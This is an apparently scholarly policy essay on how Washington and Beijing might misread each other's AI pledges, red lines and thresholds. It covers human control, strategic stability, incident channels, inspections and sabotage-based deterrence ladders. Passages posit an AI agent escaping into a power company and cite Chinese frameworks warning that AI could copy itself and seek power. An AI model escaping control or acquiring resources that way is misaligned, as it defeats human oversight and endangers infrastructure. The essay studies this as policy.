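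| 24 September 2026 | Xi, speaking beside Trump | Keep it "always under human control" | The development of AI |
| September 2026 | Chinese readout of the summit | Keep it "under human control" | AI |
| 19 November 2026 | Chinese readout from Shenzhen | 始终处于人类控制之下, keep it always under human control | AI |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, on television | Always "be involved" | Military decisions that use AI |

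The 2024 statement is the narrowest and clearest because it names one decision and requires people to control it. China issued the 2026 statements on its own. They cover all AI but do not explain what control requires or which humans should exercise it. In the September readout, Beijing added that the two countries "can" jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither joint prevention nor human control appears among the eight points that Xinhua listed as agreed, or in the White House fact sheet's passage on AI.

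On the morning of the summit, according to Roytburg, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." But hours later Xi stood next to him and called on both countries to manage AI. An American official could take Xi's words as the kind of general statement that leaders make at summits. Roytburg points out that they closely resembled what speakers at the UN Security Council had said the day before, so they were not distinctively Chinese.

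Some Chinese experts read more into them. In a state radio commentary on the summit, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), Diao Daming of Renmin University said the two countries had a responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI development so that AI would always remain under human control and serve the people. A Chinese official who shared this view could think Washington had tacitly accepted some limit on the speed of AI development. Trump had not said so, and two days before the summit he had told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

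Taken literally, Xi's wording could support an AI threshold. In an intelligence recursion, the main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, AI systems design their successors without human direction, so development would no longer be "always under human control". Officials in either country could quote Xi's sentence against such a project in the other. But Xi attached no consequence to breaking the rule, so his sentence is not a declared threshold.

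The content of the Shenzhen agreement is less clear. After returning from the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip. But Xinhua's Chinese and English accounts of the meeting do not mention military decisions.

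There are several possible explanations. The two leaders may have made an oral agreement that Beijing preferred not to publish, perhaps because it would bind the PLA. Xi may have repeated his general sentence about human control, and the Americans may have understood it to cover the armed forces. Or the two leaders may have discussed the 2024 nuclear statement and widened it in conversation. The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations, and the last two could be true without anyone having lied.

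An American official could now think that the PLA had promised to keep a person in every decision involving AI, while a Chinese official could think that Xi had restated a principle without promising anything new. The American version is also changing as others repeat it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described it as covering only "major" decisions and noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

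The verb also matters, because an officer who approves several hundred computer-generated targets in a minute is "involved" in the decision, but few people would say the officer controls it. If either government later accused the other of breaking the agreement, they would first have to work out what they had agreed to. The letter that ended the 2001 spy plane crisis was also ambiguous, but in that case both governments could read the same English text.

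### Strategic stability

For Western arms control experts, strategic stability depends mainly on how many weapons each side has and whether they would survive an attack. Li reports that many Chinese use the term more generally, to mean political trust and respect between countries. Some Chinese technical experts have adopted the Western meaning, so discussions of strategic stability sometimes split in two, with one about the whole relationship and the other about military forces.

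The Chinese term is now the official name for the relationship. In May, Xi and Trump endorsed what Beijing calls a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats this relationship as the setting for progress on AI. In September, according to Xinhua, they agreed to base the relationship on respect, fairness and reciprocity. In Shenzhen, they agreed to draw up an action plan for it.

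Diao explained on state radio that respect means respect for each other's social system, path of development and core interests. Xi made the practical meaning clearer in Shenzhen when he told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. The title of the White House fact sheet refers to "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship", which keeps two of the three Chinese principles but omits respect and strategic stability.

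A Chinese official could therefore think that Washington had agreed not to challenge the Party's rule or China's claim to Taiwan. By this standard, an American arms sale to Taipei would damage strategic stability even if it did not affect the nuclear balance. An American official who knew the term from arms control could think the two presidents had agreed to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and would see no connection with arms sales. That official might instead worry about China's new missile silos, which a Chinese counterpart could regard as compatible with trust and respect.

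AI widens the gap because it affects both meanings. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could undermine "strategic mutual trust" and damage "global strategic balance and stability". A Western analyst could agree with the paper while thinking only of AI that finds hidden missiles. But the paper puts trust first, and an AI system can damage trust even if it can't find missiles.

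Translators can explain this difference in a footnote, but that would not resolve the underlying disagreement. For example, if American officials fully understood that Beijing's version of strategic stability includes its claim to Taiwan, they would have more reason to object to the phrase.

### Arms race

The phrase "arms race" matters because Chinese officials have long promised not to take part in one, and foreigners may misunderstand what they are promising. The phrase does not, however, appear in Xinhua's September list or its accounts of Shenzhen.

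According to Li, Americans usually use "arms race" to mean a race driven by fear, in which each side builds weapons to protect itself and so frightens the other into building more. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. In Chinese usage, Li writes, an arms race is always a contest for global hegemony. When China promises to stay out of arms races, it means that it won't build a huge arsenal in order to dominate the world. It remains free to build more missiles if, for example, American missile defences threaten its ability to retaliate.

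China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, which is compatible with the promise as Li explains it. American officials who took "no arms race" to mean "no large build-up" could feel deceived. But the narrow definition makes the promise a poor guide to behaviour, since a government can nearly always describe its new weapons as defensive.

Li adds that the two kinds of race end differently. A state that seeks hegemony can't accept a rival with a larger arsenal, so it has to keep matching or exceeding its rival's numbers. A state that only wants security can stop once it has a small force that would survive an attack. In AI, a government that only wants security might tolerate being behind as long as its rival couldn't use the lead to disarm it, but one that seeks hegemony could not tolerate being behind at all.

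Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits the Chinese definition of an arms race almost perfectly. An American could reasonably hear the same ambition in China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. If the two governments agreed to avoid an AI arms race, a Chinese official could think that Washington had given up trying to dominate the field and that China could keep trying to catch up. An American official could think that both countries had agreed to slow down. Because they understood the agreement differently, each would soon see the other do things that looked like cheating.

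### What a glossary can do

Governments and scholars have tried to solve the same problem for nuclear weapons. In 2008 a non-governmental committee of American and Chinese experts published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms through the National Academies Press. In 2015 the governments of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published their own glossary, with China leading the work.

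Li calls such glossaries a "useful first step". They give interpreters and negotiators agreed translations of English and Chinese terms. But Li thinks they can't remove misunderstandings that come from different beliefs and ways of analysing security. Both glossaries already existed when Li published this in December 2015, yet Li still found that Americans and Chinese meant very different things by "security", "deterrence", "arms race" and "strategic stability".

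One of Li's examples is a disagreement that no dictionary entry would have explained, because both sides knew what an earth-penetrating nuclear warhead was. Under President George W. Bush, the United States considered such a warhead for destroying buried targets. Americans saw no reason for Beijing to worry, because the project was small, it would have added little to American power, and its stated targets were in countries other than China. Chinese experts worried that a more usable weapon would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all, which protects a country that has promised not to use them first.

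The two governments are not publicly known to have adopted a joint glossary of AI terms. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy would be well placed to draft one. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the unofficial meetings on AI and national security that the two institutions have held in neutral countries over five years.

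An AI glossary would help most with "super intelligence" and *anquan*, where a few sentences could prevent an obvious mistake. It would help less with "human control", because the two governments have not decided what they want people to control, and least with "strategic stability", because of Taiwan. Definitions might also be less useful than examples. The two delegations could each mark which of the same 20 invented incidents they would report, then compare answers. Neither would have to reveal a secret, and the exercise would expose mismatches that could make honest reporting look like concealment.

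Li suggests holding special sessions in which each side explains how it thinks. This is slower than writing definitions, and the participants may not have much influence. But such sessions could have explained the Chinese objection to the American warhead.

### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan argues that Washington and Beijing can make progress on AI without first agreeing on definitions or limits. The proposed dialogue and incident channel would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore judges them as confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. Such measures, which the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War, are voluntary and non-binding. They are meant to make rivals more transparent to each other, and so less likely to start a conflict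 by accident.

MacCarthy and Schonander similarly recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and unreliable systems. They want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, and cite official talks in Geneva in May 2024 that stalled. Xiao, a Chinese expert, also expects dialogue to help manage common risks without ending strategic competition.

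A notification can help only if it changes what the other side believes. Suppose an AI agent from China breaks into an American power company, and Washington initially thinks a deliberate attack and an accidental escape are equally likely. If Beijing would report a real escape within a day 80 per cent of the time, and would falsely report one 20 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, a report should lower Washington's estimate of a deliberate attack from 50 to 20 per cent. If Beijing would be equally likely to send the report in either case, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

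A day without a report is also evidence, and with the same figures it should raise the estimate to 80 per cent. But PLA officers need approval from the Party's leaders, which can take days. If Beijing could report only 30 per cent of escapes within a day, silence should raise the estimate only to about 53 per cent. American officials who expected a quick report would become far more suspicious than the facts justified. The two governments could reduce this danger by telling each other how long a first report usually takes.

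Confidence-building measures also require some openness, and the two governments' interests diverge on this. Bessent described the channel's purpose as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the "No. 1 and the No. 2" powers in AI. This sounds like ordinary prudence to an American, but a Chinese strategist who believes that openness favours the stronger side could hear the leader asking the follower to reveal how far behind it is. An incident report can reveal this, since describing how an AI escaped also shows something about what it can do.

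A first report through the channel might give only the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and whether anyone intended the incident, leaving out the model's design and where it was trained. American officials would learn less than they wanted about Chinese AI, but they would have what they needed to decide whether they were under attack. China might accept this more readily than a general appeal for transparency, though it would still have to trust Washington not to use the report to plan sabotage.

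## How Beijing could read an American AI threshold

Suppose an American president announced, "The United States will respond to any project that automates AI research without outside oversight." The sentence names an activity rather than a label like "super intelligence", and it seems to apply to every country. Its drafters would probably regard it as deterrence, since rivals would only have to refrain from something dangerous.

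A Chinese official reading the threshold would first have to work out what "outside" means. Every Chinese company answers to the Chinese state, so the official could conclude that Chinese companies' projects already have outside oversight and that the threshold forbids nothing China is doing. If the Americans meant inspectors from other countries, almost any automated project in China would cross the line. "Respond" is vague too. A translator could choose *huiying* (回应), which may mean no more than a reply, or *fanzhi* (反制), which means countermeasures.

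The drafters could fix these faults with a few more sentences explaining that a person must approve each new generation of AI and that foreign inspectors must be able to check that this happens. The official would then understand the demand, but could still see it very differently from the drafters.

### Threats and challenges

American security analysis usually starts with an enemy. According to Li, analysts measure a threat by the enemy's capability and intention to do harm. The introduction to Li and Zhao uses American missile defence in East Asia as an example. Someone arguing for it has to show that North Korea's missiles could harm the United States, that North Korea intends such harm, and that the defences would help.

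Li thinks Chinese analysts more often start with a "challenge", a dangerous situation in which China is vulnerable. Nobody has to intend harm, and the cause may lie inside China. China's 2008 defence white paper listed American arms sales to Taiwan as one such situation, and the "superiority of the developed countries" in the economy, science and technology, and military affairs as another.

Li calls the second situation technical lagging. Many Chinese believe that falling behind in an important technology invites attack, and Li traces the belief to the First Opium War, when Western powers invaded a country that had neglected modern science and weapons. Li mostly blames China's own isolation, so the natural remedy is to master the technology at home, even if the PLA never deploys it. China never deployed the neutron bomb, and Li thinks it developed the weapon only to understand the technology.

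American officials have missed Chinese concerns about a widening technical gap before. Chinese experts worried that American missile defence might stop China's missiles, which both sides could discuss easily. They also worried that the research would produce breakthroughs and widen the gap, whether or not the defences worked. China launched a national research effort, the 863 Program, in 1986 to address this second worry. According to Li, US–Chinese nuclear dialogues never covered that worry.

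The same thing could happen with the AI threshold. To reassure Beijing, the American drafters might add that the United States has no wish to attack or dominate China. A Chinese official could fully believe this assurance about American intentions and still object, because China would be behind in a decisive technology and would have lost one way of catching up. The next president might also have different intentions. If Washington planned to enforce the threshold by sabotage, as MAIM's supporters propose, the official could cite that plan as proof that lagging countries get attacked.

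One compromise could be for China to master the technology without deploying it, as it did with the neutron bomb. This would be harder with AI, because a system good enough to teach researchers how automated research works may already be doing what the threshold forbids. But a threshold that allowed small, supervised experiments would worry China less than a ban on the whole subject.

### Deterrence from ahead, compellence from behind

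Whether a threat deters or compels depends on the baseline, and in AI the two governments could use different baselines without noticing. Suppose American laboratories are two years ahead and the gap is closing by six months a year. An American official could treat the two-year lead as normal, so a rule that keeps both sides where they are changes nothing and counts as deterrence. A Chinese official could treat the closing gap as normal and expect China to catch up in four years. The same rule would then count as compellence, because it would force China to give up progress it is already making.

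The date of the announcement would also matter. If American laboratories had automated most of their research before the rule took effect, Washington would be forbidding China to take a step that Americans had already taken.

The table uses invented values to illustrate the effects of such a rule. It compares a world where both countries obey the rule with one where neither does.

| Effect of the rule | Leader | Follower |
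|---|---|---|
| Useful AI arrives later | −10 | −10 |
| The ranking stays as it is | +6 | −6 |
| **Cost of the rule** | **−4** | **−16** |
| Lower risk of a catastrophe | +12 | +12 |
| **Net result** | **+8** | **−4** |

The follower here fears a catastrophe as much as the leader does, but the rule still leaves it worse off. An American official who assumed that the rule burdened both countries about equally would expect China to agree readily, and might take a refusal as a sign that China was planning something reckless.

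A threat could still make the follower comply, but whether it does depends on what the follower believes about the leader's motives. In the earlier inequality, (*p* − *q*) × *C* has to exceed *G*, which is 4 here because the follower gains 4 units by refusing the rule. Suppose it would lose 20 units if punished, and it sees a 50 per cent chance of punishment if it refuses and 10 per cent if it complies. Complying reduces its expected loss by 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it complies under pressure. If it believes that the leader wants to hold it back regardless, and puts the chance of punishment if it complies at 35 per cent, complying reduces its expected loss by only 3, so it refuses.

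The table assumes that the gap is closing. If the follower instead expected automated research to put the leader too far ahead to catch, a ban would protect the follower's position. The signs in the second row would switch, so the follower would gain 8 and the leader would lose 4. A Chinese official who thought the Americans were about to pull away should therefore welcome the threshold. Chinese commentators mostly describe the opposite trend. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-backed tabloid *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who attribute the American debate about AI to anxiety over competition with China, and its headline describes China as closing the gap.

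### The slowdown debate of September 2026

The closest evidence of how China might react comes from an American executive's proposal. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on leading laboratories to slow the improvement of their models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, supported the call. Amodei wrote that slowing down worldwide would require cooperation with China. But *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on China's remote use of foreign data centres. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

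Two days later a Reuters journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the essay. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, records a short reply in which Guo called for open and inclusive development and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. He did not name Amodei or reject a slowdown outright. A comment at a press briefing is also the lowest level of official protest in the Chinese warning hierarchy, so Beijing was distancing itself from the proposal without making a major issue of it.

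State media were harsher. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial that The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes in English. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) carries the Chinese text, which describes a plan in which the Americans would first "seize China by the throat" (*qia bozi*, 卡脖子) to widen the gap, then offer conditional talks about slowing down together.

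This summary was hostile but mostly accurate, since Amodei had openly asked for both the restrictions and the cooperation. The editorial disputed his motive, claiming that the real aim was to preserve American hegemony. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who sees growing agreement on AI *anquan*, told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Some Americans were equally suspicious. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic.

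Better wording might not have helped with the least sympathetic readers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. The experts in Qi concluded that those who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both aimed to contain China. Readers who draw the same conclusion from opposite statements are relying mainly on what they already believed. However, both American camps did say that they wanted to stay ahead of China.

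None of this shows how Chinese leaders would read a real threshold. Amodei did not speak for the US government and threatened nobody, and *Global Times* is a combative newspaper whose editorials may not match what officials think in private. But the episode does show which suspicion an American president would have to overcome. There is also a practical difficulty, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting China's computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

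### Chinese voices who share the concern

The *Global Times* editorial also conceded that loss of control over AI is a problem for all humanity, and argued that excluding China would make that loss more likely. Another of the newspaper's reports, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), argues that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks. These concessions are weak evidence of real concern, because they also serve as arguments against American restrictions.

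A Chinese official would probably know the argument behind an American AI threshold. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who has chaired one of China's main AI research institutes, was writing about advanced AI by 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Some of the country's leading AI thinkers have set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) treat its founding as a pivotal moment. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four Western essays on AI safety. Most of the items summarised the warnings credibly and with some urgency, though they often avoided the subject of competition with the United States.

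The government's own concern is broader. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security published an article naming six principal risks from AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that one of them was a danger to the country's political regime. A threshold about automated research would cover little of what worries the minister. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns for similar reasons against assuming that Chinese and Western views are converging. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, was more hopeful about where Chinese views were heading, but found that Beijing's concern remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

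Many Chinese experts want safety rules but not a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions imposed "because of one concern or another". But he also wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). At the same event, Shen Xiangyang, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, called for clear laws, responsibilities and practical standards, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026).

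Gao's position fits Li's observation that economic and security interests rank equally in Chinese policy, so economic arguments often outweigh security ones. It also leaves some room for the hypothetical threshold, which forbids a way of doing research but doesn't limit how capable Chinese AI may become. A Chinese adviser who would reject a call to slow down might accept a requirement to keep a person in charge.

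### A demand for inspection

The threshold requires outside oversight, which means inspections. Those would be awkward for China, which has long relied on secrecy to protect its smaller nuclear force. Suppose China spreads a project equally over six sites and American intelligence has found four. If sabotage shut down all four, a third of the project would survive. To rule out a forbidden project, inspectors would have to learn about the other two sites, and an attacker with their findings could shut down everything.

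Complying would thus make China easier to attack. Beijing might reasonably fear that the inspections were preparation for a strike, which would raise *q*, the chance of punishment despite compliance. An American promise not to misuse the findings would help only if Beijing already trusted Washington.

The nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger, though. An army can move a missile launcher after inspectors leave and before an attacker arrives, and secrecy protects that mobility. A large data centre stays in place and gives off a lot of heat, so American satellites may find it anyway. China would lose less by admitting inspectors to a site Washington already knows about. The inspectors could also check the records of who approved each new model without copying the model or studying the building's defences. Inspectors from a third country might report only whether the site had passed.

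Equal inspection could be just as hard for Washington to accept, because Chinese inspectors would see the most advanced work in American laboratories, while American inspectors would mostly see how far behind China was. Castillo and Chan report that in September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models. A government that believes this will not readily admit Chinese inspectors. But if Washington insisted on inspecting Chinese projects while exempting American ones, Beijing would have a sound reason to call the threshold unfair.

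### Misreading or interest?

A sceptic could say that Chinese concepts would have little effect on how Beijing reads an American threshold. Chinese experts know Western deterrence theory well, and Li notes that some already use the American threat paradigm in academic research. In Li and Zhao, Li adds that the two paradigms are "not entirely exclusive", since a hostile country with strong forces is a danger under either. Li did think in 2015 that the Chinese paradigm still dominated policy research, but that was one scholar's judgement, based partly on the wording of white papers, and is more than a decade old.

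Americans also fear falling behind. According to Castillo and Chan, Amodei warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead, and Trump also wants to stay ahead. Li wrote that American strategists count only the weapons a country is deploying or plans to deploy, but many Americans now worry about AI that nobody has finished inventing. To understand how the threshold would feel in Beijing, an American official could imagine receiving the same one from a China that was two years ahead.

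The payoff table supports the sceptic because it contains no Chinese ideas. Any follower that expected to catch up would dislike a frozen ranking, and perfect translation would not change the −4 payoff. If Beijing's wariness comes mainly from its interests, its enthusiasm for thresholds should grow if Chinese laboratories take the lead. If the wariness comes from a deeper belief about vulnerability, it should persist even then, since a leader can fall behind again.

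Chinese officials could also read a fair rule much as intended. Xi has called for the development of AI to remain "always under human control", which is close to what the threshold requires. If the ranking were no longer frozen, perhaps because Washington loosened its chip restrictions in return, each country in the table would gain 2. Washington may not want to accept 2 instead of 8.

China's interests probably explain most of its likely resistance to an American AI threshold. Misreading would do narrower damage, by persuading Beijing that compliance would bring no relief and Washington that a Chinese refusal revealed a dangerous plan.

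### Which wordings would help

The drafters could lower some of these risks but not others, as the table shows.

| Wording | Probable effect in Beijing |
|---|---|
| "This applies to American projects from the same date" | Lowers the risk, if American laboratories accept the same inspection |
| "A named person must approve each new generation of AI" | Lowers the risk, because both sides can tell what the rule requires |
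| "Supervised experiments below this size may continue" | Lowers the risk by letting China study the technology |
| "We will ask for an explanation before taking any other step" | Lowers the risk that an accident or a bad report leads to sabotage |
| "If the project stops, we will not punish it" | Lowers the risk only if Beijing believes it |
| "The rule lapses after two years unless both sides renew it" | Lowers the fear of a permanent freeze, but weakens the rule |
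| "We do not seek to contain China" | Little, because it concerns intention and leaves China behind |
| "For the safety of all humanity" | Little, because both governments already use such language for different policies |
| "To preserve American leadership in AI" | Raises the risk, because it confirms the suspicion about motive |

The promise not to punish a project that stops would be the hardest to make believable. Washington restricts chip sales to China for several reasons, so the restrictions would probably continue after China complied. Beijing could then see them as the punishment Washington had promised to withhold. The drafters could reduce this risk by stating which existing measures would stay and which new ones compliance would prevent.

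Any president who had to defend the threshold at home would be tempted by the last line of the table. Members of Congress would ask why the United States was accepting limits on its own laboratories, and the easiest answer would be that the rule keeps America ahead. Chinese officials would read that answer too, and probably give it more weight than the assurances in the official text.

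## How Washington could read a Chinese AI threshold

Beijing might never announce an AI threshold in a single statement. In past disputes, it has usually issued a series of increasingly severe warnings. A threshold that emerged this way would have no clear date, and American officials could argue for months about whether it existed. Beijing could instead propose red lines for both countries to accept, as several Chinese scholars have recommended.

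### Chinese proposals for red lines

Chinese writers use "red line" in more than one sense. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) considers it critical for the two countries to define and recognise security "red lines", by which she means subjects too sensitive for cooperation. She asks both governments to state these clearly and stop adding to them, so that they can work together on everything else. Her red lines carry no threat of punishment, which an American who knew the term from deterrence theory would expect.

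Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan scholar who wants a Chinese theory of deterrence, means something closer to arms control. AsiaOne's *US, China security experpts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one the two countries could use the phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution similarly proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

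Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that the United States and China therefore need to agree on which uses are unacceptable. Cai Cuihong of Fudan also wants red lines for nuclear command. But in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she warns that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

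Other Chinese texts use similar words more loosely. An opinion piece in Beijing Review (2026) calls for "clearer safety thresholds" in high-risk applications, meaning product regulation. Fudan University's commentary on the May summit expresses hope for a shared understanding of "bottom lines". The Foreign Ministry has proposed a safety framework and an international institution under the United Nations, in proposals collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

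None of these proposals mentions what China would do if someone crossed the line, so none is a declared AI threshold. The most specific ones also concern how states use AI, especially in connection with nuclear weapons, rather than what a rival may develop. American officials looking for China's position on automated AI research would find little in them.

American analysts might find more clues in China's domestic regulation. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces concern about loss of control through a safety framework released under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. The 2024 version left open the possibility that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. Such a leap is close to the intelligence recursion that MAIM's supporters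 want to deter. If Beijing warned Washington about a project aimed at intelligence recursion, it could quote its own documents, but an American who had never heard of them might suspect that it had invented the concern for the occasion.

### One essay, three headlines

In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that shows how hard it is to classify a Chinese statement. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, but he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

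Three headlines presented the essay in different but defensible ways. Martin's made it sound like a message to the United States. Rao's emphasised that Beijing was issuing warnings while refusing to slow down. The state-run China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented it as a plan for domestic regulation.

The essay's place in the warning hierarchy favours the domestic reading. As a minister, Chen is on the third of the four levels, and he published in the cyberspace regulator's journal, not in *People's Daily*. In the opening, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen mostly praises Xi's instructions and calls AI a strategic industry that China must develop. The regulator released a new version of its safety framework the next day, at the start of National Cybersecurity Week, so the domestic calendar probably explains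 the essay's timing. Martin reports no demand on Washington and no threatened response.

But a graded warning could also begin with a mid-ranking official using general language in a minor publication. American analysts would have been right to treat Chen's essay as domestic policy, and to keep a copy in case more senior officials repeated the passage about American models.

### Missing a real warning and believing a false one

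The table shows an invented series of Chinese statements about an American project to automate AI research, with a plausible American reaction to each.

| Month | Chinese statement | American reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scholar writes that automated research could escape human control | Hardly anyone notices |
| 3 | A Foreign Ministry spokesman urges all countries to be responsible | Officials see a routine answer |
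| 6 | The Foreign Ministry issues a statement that the project endangers China's *anquan* | China specialists notice; others see a complaint about competition |
| 8 | A minor commentator accuses Washington of "playing with fire" | Newspapers report an ultimatum |
| 9 | *People's Daily* warns in an editorial that China's forbearance has limits | Officials decide they have heard this before |

In this example, American officials react most strongly to a statement with little authority. By the time China's leadership speaks through an editorial, those officials have already had one false alarm and are less inclined to listen.

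Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that did not amount to much, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff. As an invented example, suppose a Chinese threat phrase appears in 20 disputes and Beijing uses force in one of them. A reader who counts only the phrase will put the chance of force at 5 per cent. But if 16 of the uses came from minor commentators and 4 from *People's Daily* editorials, one of which preceded the use of force, a reader who checks the source will put the chance after an editorial at 25 per cent. Real figures would be hard to apply to AI, because China has never threatened force over a rival's research.

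Delaney also gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage:

- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months
- a 60 per cent chance that Washington would then back down

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will restrain American development. The same figures imply a 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17 per cent chance that China would act and Washington would not back down. If disbelief in Chinese warnings cut the chance of backing down from 60 to 30 per cent, that 17 per cent would rise to about 29 per cent. Delaney counters that China could start with small acts of sabotage, which would show that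 it was serious before it did anything drastic.

The way the American government divides its work could also delay a correct reading. AsiaOne reports that China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, along with nuclear weapons and missiles. Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that much of the expertise in both countries is outside government. Recognising a serious Chinese phrase and judging whether the project it describes is dangerous might therefore take two people, a diplomat and an engineer, who work in different organisations.

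### Two ladders of escalation

If Beijing moved from words to actions, the two governments might disagree about how serious each action was. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes MAIM, sets out a ladder of responses to a dangerous AI project. It argues that each side's readiness to use the ladder must be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage. PLA officers learn a different scale, the rising intensities of *weishe*. The table compares the two scales in general terms.

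| | MAIM's ladder | *Weishe* scale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Spying, then hidden sabotage | Public displays of weapons and resolve |
| Middle | Open cyberattacks on AI projects | Exercises, deployments, information attacks |
| High | Physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities | Small warning strikes |
| Main purpose | To stop a particular project | To change the opponent's decision |

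Unlike *weishe*, which starts in public, MAIM's ladder starts in secret. Sabotage that looks like a technical fault sends the victim no message. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who would carry it out, but they also want early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Although a general fear of sabotage doesn't require a known culprit, this message does, because the rival has to know whose line it crossed.

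Washington could also misread a public display. If the PLA tested a missile to show its anger about an American AI project, American officials would probably think first of Taiwan. Beijing could say the test was about the AI project, but that message would have to reach Americans who took the warning hierarchy seriously.

The most dangerous difference concerns information attacks. Chinese texts place some of them below war, but an American commander who lost early warning to one might expect missiles to follow. Even an attack limited to AI facilities could seem like the start of a war. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on it may look more serious than the attacker intended. American officials who had MAIM's ladder in mind would also expect physical attacks on data centres next and prepare for them. A Chinese commander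 might instead plan to pause and see whether Washington gave way before deciding whether to attack again.

Some of this misreading is avoidable. Xiao suggests that the two governments agree on protected kinds of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity. If early-warning systems were on such a list, neither government could still treat an attack on them as a moderate signal. But part of these attacks' value in PLA doctrine is their military effect, so Beijing might not want to give them up even if it fully understood the American fear.

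### What silence implies

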